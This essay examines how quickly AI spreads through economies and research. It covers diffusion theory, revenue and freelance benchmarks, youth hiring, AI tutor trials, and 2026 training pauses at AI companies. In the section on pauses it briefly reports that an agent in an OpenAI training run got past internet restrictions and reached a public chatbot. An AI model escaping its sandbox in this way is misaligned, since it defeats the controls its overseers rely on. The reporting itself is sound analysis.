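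The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks diffusion also determines which countries become powerful. In many theories, a country rises by inventing first and dominating the newest industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a general-purpose technology adds most to a country's power when it reaches many industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and overtook Britain. In its summary of the book, the Elliott School at Ding's university stresses the institutions that spread a technology through the whole economy. Ding puts most weight on schools that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. The English counties that industrialised most fit the same pattern, since they had many skilled mechanics.

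Ding said in a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank, that the book examines how technology helped Britain rise, if technology was the driving force, and does not offer an overarching explanation of that rise. The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, in which rivals could buy or copy the important machines. An AI company that kept its best models to itself and used them only for its own research would be a new kind of case.

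People who expect faster change reply that AI can do part of the work of adoption. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, teach the staff to use it and draft the application to the regulator. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that safety rules hold companies back much, citing a very influential website that released an untested update. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do no longer apply.

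The website example is a weak answer to the point about hospitals, because the website's owner needed nobody's permission. The argument that AI can do the work of its own adoption is stronger, but only where work is what is missing, since AI cannot grant itself a licence or take legal responsibility for a patient. If that is right, AI should spread quickly where adoption mostly requires software and instruction, and slowly where it requires permission, trust or a change in other people's habits.

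### Sales and freelance work

Sales are the fastest-growing measure of AI use. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. That growth is hard to reconcile with the view that diffusion has hardly begun, at least among people who write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a surge in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents early in the year. Programmers can test what an agent writes, and their employers need no licence to use one.

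But $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the customers are abroad. One company's sales also include customers it took from competitors. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so compute may limit the use of AI as well as research on it.

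Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be much more or less than the tool is worth to them. Forecasters still use it as evidence of what AI can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted revenue as one way to estimate how close AI is to automating coding, because they doubted that METR's time horizons alone could show this.

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI could replace a freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

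This is a very large gain in ability, but the index does not measure how often clients replace freelancers with AI. Freelance projects should be among the easiest jobs to hand over, because the client already sends out a description and gets back a finished product. Japanese weaving workshops that had no shafts to remove were in a similar position when they adopted electric motors.

A client who uses AI must still check the result. Suppose a professional needs ten hours for a project, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the professional redoes every failure from the beginning. The average project then takes

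2 + (share of failures × 10) hours

At a success rate of 2.5%, the work takes an average of 11.75 hours with AI, compared with 10 hours without it. At 21% it takes 9.9 hours, which is barely an improvement, and at 41.3% it takes 7.9 hours, a saving of about a fifth. On these assumptions, clients would have had no reason to use AI until the success rate passed 20%, after which the benefit would have grown steadily. AI's ability can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on use, and then use can spread quickly.

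In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI will raise productivity slowly, mainly because people must check its output. He calls this checking a "verification tax". A spreadsheet does arithmetic correctly, so its user needs to check only the inputs, but an AI can write something false that looks plausible, and checking it takes the expertise that the AI was meant to replace. One large New York law firm filed a court motion containing invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found. In customer support, where managers can easily judge an answer, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, mostly by helping novices.

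Frey's argument explains the difference between coding and law well. It is weaker as a forecast, because the tax falls as AI makes fewer mistakes and people find easier ways to check its work. Frey also relies on METR's outdated trial of software developers. The article's national figures are old too. They show that American output per hour, adjusted for how intensively firms used workers and machines, grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Most of Anthropic's increase in revenue came later.

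### Jobs and hiring

Economists have found declines among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not the wider fall in employment that would be expected if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a news report from Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

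These studies compare occupations much as Dittmar compared cities with and without presses, so they have the same limits. A gap between exposed and other jobs may mean that employers hired fewer young people, or that young people found work in other occupations. The stable French headcount shows that total employment has not fallen noticeably, but the number of young workers could still have fallen if older workers stayed longer.

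The timing also makes AI's role hard to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but few firms had reorganised their work around it within months, and interest rates were rising in many countries at the time. Higher rates discourage hiring in every occupation, which would explain why Canadian youth hiring also fell where AI mattered little. They do not easily explain why the French decline was larger in occupations exposed to AI. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. In that case AI would have affected jobs before it was widely used, and a historian who looked for its effects only after wide use would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

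A fall in junior hiring could slow AI's spread later. Frey warns that firms training fewer junior lawyers and analysts will eventually lack people who can check AI's work. The Stanford gap is in the age group where such a shortage would begin, although nobody has yet measured one.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors are the closest modern counterpart to one invention arriving in different societies. Because researchers assigned the tutors at random, the trials avoid the problem that adopters may already have been changing.

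In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with the stronger pupils gaining most. The overall gain is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year.

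*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university, across 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with access to an AI tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

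In Sierra Leone a teacher organised the sessions, while in Tennessee pupils could ignore the tutor. This may explain the different results, but it does not prove that the teacher made the difference. The Tennessee result shows that having access to a tutor is different from using it. If one pupil in ten used a tutor enough to gain 0.26 standard deviations and the rest ignored it, the average gain would be only 0.026. The tutor would have worked for the pupils who used it, but it would not have succeeded overall if few pupils wanted to use it.

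Assignment was random only within each trial, but the trials differed in much more than who led the sessions. They used different tools, lasted different lengths of time, involved pupils of different ages and measured different outcomes. One trial measured mathematics scores and another final grades, which may reflect different things. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product. A teacher-led programme changes lessons too, so part of the Sierra Leone gain may have come from eight weeks of well-organised mathematics teaching rather than from the software.

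Researchers could better test whether the tutor and teacher-led sessions make each other more effective by randomly assigning classes to the same tutor, to teacher-led sessions, to both or to neither. Running that trial in both Tennessee and Sierra Leone would also show whether the results differ by country.

### Pauses at AI companies

Institutions can also change how quickly AI improves, because people can stop a training run. Takeoff forecasts usually assume that this influence stays constant. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably become able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

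By then, companies had already slowed some of their work. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described training pauses at both companies. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from AI company employees asking for slower development. The letter and the incidents came within weeks of each other, so it is unclear from the dates which mattered more, but the companies' own explanations concern the incidents.

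OpenAI paused work again from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it stopped training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models. An agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Amodei Declares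 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also proposes a measure that leads to longer delays, a waiting period before a company may use each new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

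| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Fully automated AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Fully automated AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
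| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimate for Anthropic's delay assumes that all other research continues. During the six weeks, researchers can still develop better algorithms and improve existing models through post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, as Amodei's comparison with rivals implies, but a more distant milestone is hardly delayed.

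This estimate is reasonable only if pretraining is not the scarce input. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They were responding to a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows remarkable acceleration in pretraining over about the past year. If that acceleration is behind much of AI's recent progress, a late run should delay progress by more than two or three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

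The assumption that other research continues unchanged is also doubtful. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The forecasting model is also open to revision, as the large change in its dates in December 2025 showed. An estimated delay is probably less sensitive to such changes than a predicted date, because many errors affect both the delayed and the undelayed forecast, but it is still sensitive to the assumed contribution of pretraining.

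A waiting period has a larger effect because it lengthens every round of improvement, which is the limit Ord's equations describe. But companies keep using their previous model during the wait, and Gould and Bostock note that this model is only slightly behind. Lifland's estimates also assume, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid some of the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

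None of these estimates shows whether the delays were worthwhile. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security, and six weeks of that work may reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The estimates also leave out the response of rivals, who might follow Anthropic's example, as Amodei hopes, or use the time to catch up.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a way to slow AI research that would also speed up the spread of AI. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and skilled people from that research into running AI for customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. On Ding's theory, a country that did this might lose little power, because it would still be spreading AI through its economy. That depends on no rival's laboratory reaching a software intelligence explosion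 first, which has no precedent in the three industrial revolutions Ding studied.
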